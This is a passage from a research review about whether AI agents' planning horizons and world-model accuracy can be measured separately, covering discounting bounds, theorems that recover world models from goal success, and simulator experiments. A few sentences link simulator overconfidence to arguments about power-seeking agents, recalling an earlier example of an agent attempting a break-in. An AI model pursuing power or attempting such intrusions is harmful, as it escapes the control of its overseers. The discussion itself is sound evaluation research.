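Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set of those that are optimal in some environment. Suppose a policy is optimal in an environment at $\gamma = 0.5$. If that environment is slowed down so that it has an 8/9 chance of staying unchanged at each step, an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ will discount each real change by an average factor of 0.5, because it has to wait for the change to happen. It therefore ranks policies in the slowed environment just as an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ ranks them in the original, so the same policy is optimal.

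The paper turns this into an upper limit on the planning loss:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}}_{\text{truncation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\eta}}}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\eta$.

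The truncation term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards. It equals $R_{\max}$ times the difference between the two horizons, $1/(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is zero when they are equal. The estimation term is the loss from the model's errors. It grows with $\gamma$, both because errors affect more future steps and because there are more candidate policies, and it shrinks as the amount of data, $N$, increases. Making the horizon ten times longer multiplies this term by at least 100. Offsetting that increase takes at least 10,000 times as much data, because the term shrinks only with the square root of $N$. The sum of the two terms is usually smallest at an intermediate $\gamma$, which rises as $N$ grows.

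The bound shows how the best horizon depends on the amount of data, but its values are too large to be of much use. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the truncation term alone is 90 times the maximum reward, and no policy can lose more than 100 times the maximum reward. For 10 states, 2 actions and 95% confidence, the estimation term doesn't fall to 10 times the maximum reward until the agent has seen each action in each state about 2,700 times. With less data than that, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

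### The experiment with 1,000 random problems

To check this prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action could lead to 5 of the states. They set $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ to 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. For every problem, they drew 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten random actions. The agent estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from each data set and planned with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99.

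In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as $\gamma$ increased. More data reduced the loss and raised the best $\gamma$, and this pattern held in almost all of the 1,000 problems. Even with 50 trajectories, the average best $\gamma$ was below 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of less than three steps. With this data, an agent that planned over the full hundred-step horizon would usually have earned less than one that looked three steps ahead, even when both were judged over the hundred-step horizon.

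A similar trade-off appears when the model is exact but the environment is too large to search fully. Jiang and colleagues tested this in RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, using a search algorithm that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator. With 5,000 sampled futures per decision, the robot did best at a fairly small search depth, even though an episode lasts hundreds of steps. The best depth increased with 20,000 and 100,000 samples. The simulator was equally accurate in all three cases, but with fewer samples the robot had a less accurate estimate of the futures the simulator could generate.

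Engineers can also use cross-validation to choose the horizon. Jiang and colleagues tested this by having the agent plan with part of the data and checking the resulting policy against the rest. No fixed $\gamma$ did best for every amount of data, but cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed value for each amount. Engineers who tune their systems this way will tend to give longer horizons to systems with better models, so an evaluator could find that fidelity and horizon rise together across deployed systems.

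### How the structure of a problem changes the best horizon

Two agents with equally accurate models may need different horizons because their problems differ. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticise the earlier limit on planning loss as loose because it takes no account of this. Their own version includes two properties of the problem:

- **Action variation** is how much the choice of action changes the probabilities of the next state. If it is zero, the agent can't influence what comes next, so it may as well take the best immediate reward.
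- **Value-function variation** is the difference in value between the best and worst states. If it is small, it hardly matters where the agent ends up.

A system that recommends films, for example, loses nothing by planning only one step ahead if today's recommendation has no effect on what the user will want tomorrow. A better model wouldn't change that. The new limit is tighter than the old one when the model is accurate enough, and this was the case in most of the random problems that Lefebvre and Durand sampled.

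The Blackwell discount factor is the value of $\gamma$ above which raising $\gamma$ no longer changes the optimal policy. If it is 0.8 in some environment, optimal agents with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.999$ behave identically there. An evaluator who watches the two agents in that environment can't tell which has the longer horizon, however long the test runs. To measure a long planning horizon, the evaluator needs an environment in which distant consequences would change the best action.

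Lefebvre and Durand tested whether the Blackwell discount factor also depends on how much an agent can observe. They took 10,000 random problems with 10 states each and merged states so that the agent could tell apart only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all the states looked the same, an agent with $\gamma = 0$ did as well as any other.

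In a second experiment, agents learned to balance a pole on a moving cart using a standard trial-and-error algorithm that builds no separate world model. With accurate sensors, the agents with the longest horizon ($\gamma = 0.98$) did best. With some noise in the sensor readings, a shorter horizon could do better, and with a lot of noise no agent learned the task at any horizon. This suggests that the trade-off isn't limited to agents that plan with an explicit model, although the experiment covered only one simple task.

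### How goals can reveal a world model

Evaluators can usually observe what an agent does, but not the model it relies on. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces attempts to infer the model from behavior back to the good-regulator theorem of 1970, which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a regulator acts deterministically. A device that did the same thing in every state would also act deterministically, even though it had no model of the system.

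Richens and colleagues base their own theorem on an agent's success at achieving goals. The environment is a Markov decision process without the reward and the discount factor, and the agent chooses its actions based on the goal it is given. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. These can be combined into sequences, and the goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. In their example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot needs some information about how likely the repair is to succeed.

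The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ achieves it at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth $n$, although the proof needs only a small subset of these goals.

To find the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result, an examiner gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. The agent has to pull the lever 20 times, returning to it after each attempt, and its first move commits it to one of two outcomes:

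- the gate opens at most $k$ times;
- the gate opens more than $k$ times.

The examiner repeats the question with increasing values of $k$. At $k = 5$ the gate has a 58% chance of opening more than five times, so the best agent commits to "more than". At $k = 6$ it has a 61% chance of opening at most six times, so the agent switches. The examiner divides 6 by 20 and gets 0.30, without seeing the gate or looking inside the agent.

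A less reliable agent may switch at the wrong point, but the error is bounded. With $\delta = 0.5$, it can choose either option at $k = 5$ and $k = 6$, where the two chances are close, but it must choose correctly at $k = 4$ and $k = 7$. It must therefore switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate is between 0.25 and 0.35. Each attempt uses two sub-goals (pulling the lever and getting the specified result) and the first move uses another, so a goal with 20 attempts has depth 41.

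In general, if $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the estimate that the examiner gets from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error when $P = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 501 | 0.9 | 0.10 |

To halve the error, the agent has to succeed at goals about four times as deep. The last row shows that even a very unreliable agent needs an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. An agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 501 has the same guaranteed model accuracy as a flawless agent at depth 51.

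The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If $P = 0.01$, the estimate from an agent that is flawless at depth 51 can be off by 0.02, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03. An error below 0.005 would require the agent to be flawless at a depth of about 800. This is a problem for predicting accidents, because the event that matters most may be a dam failure with a one-in-a-hundred chance.

### Why short-sighted agents need no model

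At depth 1, the formula gives no guarantee. Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem to find out whether this was just a weakness of their method. It covers myopic agents, which pursue only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, an examiner can learn nothing about the value of any transition probability from its choices.

The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any probabilities between 0 and 1. More generally, a myopic agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If lever A is more likely to work than lever B, the agent pulls lever A, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 49%.

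"Myopic" here is not quite the same as having a low discount factor. Goal depth counts sub-goals, regardless of how long they take. An "eventually" goal has no deadline, so a goal of depth 1 could take a thousand steps. Neither theorem covers such a goal, because it is too shallow for the first and not immediate enough for the second. Deep goals also needn't require much foresight. In the lever example, the agent makes one informed choice at the start and then repeats the same routine 20 times.

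### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified version of the questioning procedure to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. The average errors for some of the settings were:

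| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper questions reduced the error up to a depth of about 50 and made little difference after that, likely because the answers already revealed the agent's own model quite precisely and most of the remaining error was in that model. More training reduced the error much further and let the agents handle deeper goals at the same average failure rate.

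Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about any of them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average, which suggests that the assumption of success at every goal is stronger than necessary. But Richens and colleagues gave these agents explicit world models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour but doesn't show that agents trained without one will develop it.

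### Random choices, hidden states and uneven skill

The original theorem covers only agents that never act at random and can observe the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions, as long as the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or question would get at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. The lever question has far more, because the gate can open six times out of 20 in 38,760 different orders.

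The result for hidden states seems surprisingly strong because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, which could then never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so after its first choice the agent can wander at random until it happens to do what the goal requires. Only the first choice depends on knowing the transition probability. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized.

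*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) does use tests based on observations, and reaches a different conclusion. Two environments with different hidden workings can produce exactly the same observations, so good performance doesn't reveal the transition probabilities. But to perform well, the agent must remember enough to distinguish two histories if they make different futures likely and the tests depend on the difference. For example, reservoir software that does well on questions about leaks must remember whether the pressure alarm has sounded. The two papers' results are compatible because they assume the agent succeeds at different tasks.

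For fully observable environments, Nayebi also replaces the requirement that an agent succeed at every goal with the requirement that it perform well on average over a set of test goals. This makes the theorem easier to apply to real agents, but it then guarantees the model's accuracy only on average, so the model could still be badly wrong about a few transitions. Even perfect transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. For example, if two medicines each cure half of all patients, the probabilities don't show whether a patient who recovered on one would have recovered on the other.

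In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions using only the goal and the current state, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some deep goal on which the agent exceeds that rate. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition.

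An experiment tested this in a maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at transitions that had passed the check, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed. The agent was the same in both cases, so a single fidelity score for the whole maze would have hidden the difference. However, the check compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, which an auditor can get in a simulator but not in a situation that nobody yet understands.

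### The asymmetry between fidelity and success

An agent that succeeds at deep goals throughout a domain must have an accurate model of that domain, but an accurate model doesn't guarantee success. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess knows exactly what position each move produces, but will still lose to any good player. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might know its environment well and fail because it plans badly. Their procedure could miss this knowledge, though probes of the agent's internal activations might find it. A system like Scientist AI might have an excellent model but no goals.

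Aiming far ahead guarantees neither success nor an accurate model, since anyone can set $\gamma$ to 0.999 in an agent that has learned nothing.

An evaluator can therefore learn more from an agent's success than from its failure. If the agent does well on a broad range of deep goals, a separate test of its fidelity in the same domain may add little. Poor performance is harder to interpret because the cause could be the agent's model or its planning. For this reason, Lu and colleagues make no claims about transitions that fail their check. They also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so bad behaviour alone can't show what the agent believes.

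Scores for long tasks and for fidelity should tend to rise together, but they would still measure different things. The theorems rule out an agent that succeeds broadly at deep goals with a poor model of the same domain. They allow an agent to have an accurate model but no long-term aims, or long-term aims but a poor model.

The theorems are hard to apply to real systems. They require an environment with a finite number of states and rules that don't change over time. Even the environment with 20 states has 2,000 transition probabilities, each of which takes its own series of questions to estimate, and nobody can list the states of a company or a power grid. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible events, such as permanent shutdown or a dam collapse, which are central to many arguments about dangerous AI.

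An examiner may be able to recover a model from an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't use that model to plan. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the policy contains the information in the model. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a huge table would meet the theorem's conditions without looking ahead. Someone else also supplies the goal in their framework, so an agent could pass every test at depth 500 and have no long-term aims of its own.

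## Experiments that change one and hold the other fixed

An experimenter who controls an agent's software can replace its world model while keeping its planner, or change how far ahead the planner searches while keeping the model. If nothing else changes, any difference in results comes from that change. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on small agents with learned simulators. In experiments on language agents, they have mostly varied prediction quality, because a trained language model has no setting for its planning horizon.

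### How small errors compound

Errors compound over many steps because each prediction builds on the one before. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 steps of a 20-step prediction right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a model got every step wrong in 5% of runs and every step right in the rest, its accuracy per step would still be 95%, but 95% of its runs would be free of errors, however long they were. The calculation also doesn't cover what happens after the first error, when models with equal one-step accuracy can behave very differently.

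*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates this with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each bullet fired and gains 10 for a hit, plus another 10 if the hit is in line with the target's bullseye. The bullseyes slide back and forth. When one is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it will move next, so a model given only the current image can't reliably predict that movement. The model can predict everything else perfectly, and an agent could score well without ever aiming at a bullseye.

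Suppose two such models make the same errors on real images, so they get the same score on a one-step test. The first misplaces a bullseye, which produces an image that never occurs in the game. It makes more mistakes from that unfamiliar image, and its predicted targets tend to vanish within a few steps, so it is almost useless for planning. The second model still makes reasonable predictions from a faulty image, so its targets remain and a planner can use it.

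Talvitie also proved that one-step accuracy gives a weaker guarantee than accuracy over many steps. The proof covers environments without randomness and planners that test each action by simulating what follows, with later actions chosen by a rule that ignores the state. A guarantee based on one-step errors has to assume that the model never recovers from a mistake. In a long simulation, this multiplies the weight of every mistake by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

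One remedy is to train the model on its own faulty predictions, with the real next state as the correct answer. This can backfire in a random environment. Suppose a real coin lands heads and the model's simulated coin lands tails. If both coins then stay put, the model correctly predicts that its own coin will still show tails, but the training procedure marks this as an error because the real coin shows heads.

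### Changing the search depth with the model fixed

*HaM-World* (2026) describes a world model for simulated robots and includes a test in which only plan length changes. The planner samples 128 action sequences, uses the model to predict the rewards of each, and samples again near the best ones. After six rounds, it carries out only the first action and replans, as in model predictive control. The researchers trained the system with 6-step plans, froze the model's weights, and tried longer plans.

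| Task | Score with 6-step plans | Best score (plan length) | Score with 20-step plans | Prediction error after 5 steps | Prediction error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | 1.4 | 11.6 |

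The best plan length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks, and performance on three of them was worse with 20-step plans than with 6-step plans. We would expect this pattern from Jiang and colleagues' bound when a model is imperfect. The gains at 12 and 14 steps are not much larger than the usual spread between training runs, so they could be noise. The drop on Finger Spin, where a robot finger must keep an object turning, is far too large to be noise.

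Prediction error explains only part of the pattern. Cartpole had the lowest error after 20 steps and was the only task where 20-step plans beat 6-step plans. But Reacher lost only 16% of its score, while Finger Spin, which had a lower error, lost 86%. The planner also used the same number of samples for every plan length, even though a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a 6-step one. Some of the loss may therefore come from a less thorough search of the possible plans.

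The test varied search depth but not the agent's objective. The discount factor stayed at 0.99, and the planner added an estimate of all the reward after the plan's last step, so rewards a hundred steps away could influence the choice of action even with 6-step plans. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the agent's objective gave more weight to distant rewards.

It does show that the ranking of two models by fidelity can depend on the number of steps. On Finger Spin, HaM-World's error after three steps was 0.72, against 3.48 for an older system called TD-MPC2. After 20 steps it was 11.55 against 3.90, and TD-MPC2 had the lower error on all four tasks. (Each system's error is in its own internal coordinates, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.)

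In another test, *HaM-World* held the candidate action sequences fixed and changed the model. In each of 600 scenarios, the HaM-World model and TD-MPC2 started from the same state and scored the same 64 sequences. HaM-World's top choice was the best available 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2, and following its choices earned an average return of 123 instead of 97. A planner can still choose well with wrong scores, as long as the best sequence ranks first. The two models also predict rewards differently, so better predictions of movement may not explain the whole gap.

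### Better one-step predictions and worse results on distant goals

In the matched test, the more accurate model made better choices. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found the opposite for distant goals while trying to reproduce the results of LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from images. In the test environment, TwoRoom, a dot has to reach a goal in two rooms joined by a door.

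Singh compared three checkpoints, which are saved sets of a model's weights. One was the original developers' release, and the other two came from Singh's training runs before and after a series of corrections. All three used the same planner on the same episodes, 50 per test. The goal in each episode was the position a recorded run had reached 25 or 100 frames after its start. The one-step error in the table is relative to a forecast that nothing moves, so lower is better and 1 matches that forecast.

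| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, before corrections | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's, after corrections | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with accuracy for nearby goals, but the least accurate checkpoint did best by a wide margin for distant ones. The other two tended to overshoot. They reached more of the distant goals than random moves did, but after 50 steps they were, on average, slightly further from those goals. Allowing 150 steps helped the least accurate checkpoint a lot and the others very little, as one would expect if the first was running out of steps and the others were heading the wrong way.

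Singh suggests that a sharper model may push the planner towards the largest possible moves, but hasn't tested this. Context length could also explain the result, because both of the more accurate checkpoints take three frames as input, while the least accurate one takes a single frame. Three checkpoints are too few to separate the effects of accuracy and context length. The training runs also differed in other settings, including the learning rate. All the results come from one task, with one random seed per checkpoint. For nearby goals the differences could be chance, but for distant goals the least accurate checkpoint's lead over each of the others is statistically clear.

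The distant goals were also unusual. No recording was longer than 101 frames, so a goal 100 frames ahead could come only from a recording that had run to the limit. The software that generated the data had reached its own target in only 91 of these 6,056 recordings, so the dot was often heading for a place where that software had run out of time.

Singh gives another reason not to generalise from a few checkpoints. In a preregistered experiment, the least accurate checkpoint's success rate was 39 percentage points higher for goals in the starting room than for equally distant goals in the other room. The difference shrank to 13 points when Singh corrected the scale of the actions, and it disappeared with the most accurate checkpoint.

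The experiment varied model accuracy and goal distance but fixed the planner's search depth at 25 steps, so nearby goals fell within one plan and distant goals usually didn't. Changing only the goal can matter more than changing the model. When Singh replaced the goal 25 frames ahead with the recorded run's own target, the success rate of the original developers' checkpoint fell from 84% to 8% on the same 50 episodes, even with three times as many steps. An evaluator who measured only one-step error would have missed these effects and picked the wrong checkpoint for distant goals.

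### Plans that succeed only inside the simulator

Language models can also serve as simulators. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and carry them out simultaneously. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models on records of human games and prompted two closed models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol. Each model had to predict the next board position.

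They varied the simulator's accuracy by giving it either every player's orders or only those of the player it was helping. The smaller Qwen model predicted the whole next board correctly 60% of the time with all the orders and 20% of the time with one player's.

Errors compounded in the same experiment. Given one player's orders and the true board at each step, the smaller Qwen model scored 86 out of 100 on the fifth step, on a measure that gives credit for each correctly placed unit. It scored 55 when it had to build on its own predictions. Even with everyone's orders, the larger Qwen model got the entire fifth board right only 13% of the time from its own predictions, compared with 69% from the true board. If each of the five steps independently had a 69% chance of being right, all five would be right 15% of the time, which is close to the observed 13%. The same calculation is less accurate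 for the smaller model, giving 12% when the observed rate was 6%.

Ni and colleagues then had an agent play from 500 starting boards and counted a game as a success if the agent finished ten rounds with at least as many supply centres as it started with. DipNet, a program that imitates human players, controlled both the agent and its opponents. The agent first played inside the language model's simulation. The researchers then replayed its orders in the real game engine, where the opponents could respond to the true board but the agent couldn't change its orders. The agent succeeded in 65% of games played directly in the engine.

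| Simulator | Orders the simulator received | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | everyone's | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | everyone's | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-6-Luna | everyone's | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-6-Sol | everyone's | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | the agent's | 83% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | the agent's | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-6-Luna | the agent's | 61% | 38% |
| GPT-6-Sol | the agent's | 84% | 40% |

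Without access to the opponents' orders, every simulator made the agent look much more successful than it was. GPT-6-Luna's 18% has a different cause. The model often produced boards on which the game couldn't continue, and these counted as failures.

DipNet always makes the same move in the same position, so a perfect simulator would have reproduced the real games and the replays would have succeeded 65% of the time. The whole shortfall therefore comes from errors in the simulation, although an agent that could revise its orders would probably have recovered some of it. The comparison between the two conditions is unusually clean for the Qwen models because the weights, the agent and the length of the game stayed the same. The loss of accuracy lowered their replay success by about nine percentage points.

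Considering more options didn't help when the simulator was poor. In a separate test, the agent used the smaller Qwen model as a simulator to predict which of up to ten possible sets of orders would lead to the best board. When the model was given every player's orders, more options led to more supply centres, and a version trained on more data did almost as well as the real engine. When it was given only the agent's orders, the predicted gains kept rising with the number of options, but the real gains hardly changed. With more options, the agent was more likely to find one whose results the simulator overestimated.

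All the opponents followed one fixed policy, so the numbers might differ against people, who adapt. The result still matters for arguments about power-seeking, because those also involve agents predicting how others will respond. An agent could know the rules of its world well, as the Qwen models did when they had everyone's orders, and still badly overestimate its chance of success. It would then resemble agent Y in the earlier break-in example, which attempted something it was unlikely to achieve.

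### Improving the predictions while the agent works

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the world model's predictions without changing the agent. Its system, WorldEvolver, keeps the weights of both the agent and the world model fixed. It stores the outcomes of earlier actions, writes short rules when a prediction turns out to be wrong, and shows the agent only predictions with high enough confidence. The tests used two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments).

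With Gemma-4-26B as the world model, the share of predictions that exactly matched the next observation rose from 4% to 53% in ALFWorld and from less than 1% to 52% in ScienceWorld. Task success changed much less. The table compares agents without a world model to agents with WorldEvolver. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways to prompt a language model to reason before it acts.

| Agent | ALFWorld, without → with | ScienceWorld, without → with |
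|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | 23.9% → 26.1% | 44.4% → 52.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | 26.1% → 27.6% | 42.2% → 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | 49.3% → 50.8% | 65.6% → 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | 50.0% → 47.0% | 60.0% → 63.3% |

ALFWorld had 134 tasks and ScienceWorld had 90, so many of these differences amount to two or three tasks. The largest gains were Gemma's on ScienceWorld, at seven tasks each. Results for GPT-5.4-mini were mixed, and the confidence intervals with and without a world model overlapped in all four cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model could work out the effects of many actions by itself, which left less for a simulator to add.

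They also cleared WorldEvolver's memory between tasks. In ScienceWorld, exact predictions fell from 52% to 21%, but task success fell by only about one percentage point. The two drops are not fully comparable, because in the planning test the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, so the world model could relearn what it needed. A more general reason for the small effect is that a wrong prediction does no harm if the agent would have chosen the same action anyway, or if it can correct its mistake after seeing what happened.

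In a preliminary test that isolated the value of good predictions more directly, Zhang and colleagues gave the same agent no predictions, noisy predictions or perfect predictions, and compared its actions with those of a teacher. The agent chose better with perfect predictions than with none, and worse with noisy ones. The test measured only single choices, so it doesn't show how many more tasks the agent would have finished.

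### Agents with a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on whole tasks with perfect predictions available. The four kinds of task included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto marked squares. At each turn, an agent could either act in the real environment or get a prediction by trying an action in an exact copy of it.

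When models could use the copy as a simulator, the average success rate fell for six of the nine, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator in 7% of cases, GPT-5 in 21%, and Llama-4-Maverick in almost all of them. Llama-4-Maverick's success rate dropped from 35% to 27% even though it used the simulator so often. Requiring agents to simulate before acting lowered the average success rate on every task.

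On a separate set of questions about images, the simulator was a video generator, which could be wrong. Five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time, GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed.

Qian and colleagues blame the agents' poor ability to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. Some agents replanned repeatedly without making progress. Agents that used the simulator more often succeeded less often, but this could be because they used it more on hard tasks. Another possible cause is the published procedure, in which a simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left.

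These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use a simulator better. GPT-5 already did on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% with the simulator. For the older models, better predictions were not enough. Measuring fidelity by the simulator's accuracy would have given every agent a perfect score, which would have been almost no help in predicting how well it would do.

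### Execution as a possible third factor

An agent with accurate predictions and a good plan can still make a mistake while carrying out the plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) isolated this kind of failure by giving language models both the knowledge and the plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and at every turn it received the words to look up. It only had to find their numbers and add them to a running total.

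Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it. The problem resembles the one in Shooter, except that the faulty input here is the model's record of its own work.

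If steps are independent, an agent that gets each one right with probability $p$ has a 50% chance of finishing a task of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$ steps without a mistake. At 99% per step this is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points, but the agent could complete tasks ten times as long. It wouldn't need a longer planning horizon to complete them, because someone else supplies the plan. METR's time horizon could therefore rise even if agents' planning horizons stayed the same.

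It is debatable whether execution is fully separate from fidelity. A running total is part of the state of the task, so an agent with the wrong total has a false belief about its own situation. But the agent can get the total wrong even when it knows the dictionary and the rules for adding perfectly. A fidelity test covering only that knowledge would not predict the failure, and neither would a test of how much weight the agent gives to distant rewards.

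### Whether the two can move independently

Researchers changed fidelity and search depth separately in these experiments, but the effects aren't additive. A 20-step search helped slightly on Cartpole but severely hurt performance on Finger Spin, so a score for search depth means little without knowing the model's accuracy over that many steps on that task.

There is much less evidence about the effect of changing how far into the future consequences count. Researchers did not vary this in any of these experiments to measure its effect on an agent's predictions or behaviour. They changed search depth, the distance of a goal or the accuracy of a simulator, while the objective came from a fixed discount factor, an assigned task or a program trained to imitate people. Researchers could test the effect directly in language agents by training two copies of the same model, one rewarded for immediate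 results and the other for much later results, and then comparing how well they predict the world. If training for distant results also improved the predictions, fidelity and planning horizon would tend to rise together in trained agents.

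## Looking inside networks for world models and lookahead

A trained language model has no discount factor for an evaluator to read, but researchers can record the numbers it computes as it runs and search them for a representation of the world or a plan. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers have found whole board positions in a small network trained on Othello, plans about 50 moves long in a network that solves puzzles, and plans for the next few words in language models.

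### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model's layers then update these lists in turn. The list for one token after one layer is called an activation. *PatchLens* (2026) divides methods for studying activations into observational ones, which read an activation without changing it, and interventional ones, which change it and measure the effect on the output.

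The most common observational method is the linear probe. To find out whether a model represents leaks when it reads reports about dams, a researcher would:

1. run the model on a few thousand reports and save the last token's activation at one layer;
2. label each report according to whether the dam was leaking;
3. fit a weight to every number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for leaking dams and low for sound ones;
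4. test the weights on reports that played no part in the fitting.

If the probe does well on the new reports, the activation contains information about leaks. But that information may be obvious from the text. If most reports of a leak use the word "seepage", a search for that word could do as well as the probe. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

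$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

With a ceiling of 1, a probe score of 0.8 recovers 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.2, but only 20% if the floor is 0.75. Garg applied this measure to an earlier claim that Llama-2 models represent where places are. For places around the world, the letters in a place's name alone give a score of 0.61, but the probes still recovered most of the gap between that floor and the ceiling. For places within New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, so they may have picked up little more than borough names and street numbers.

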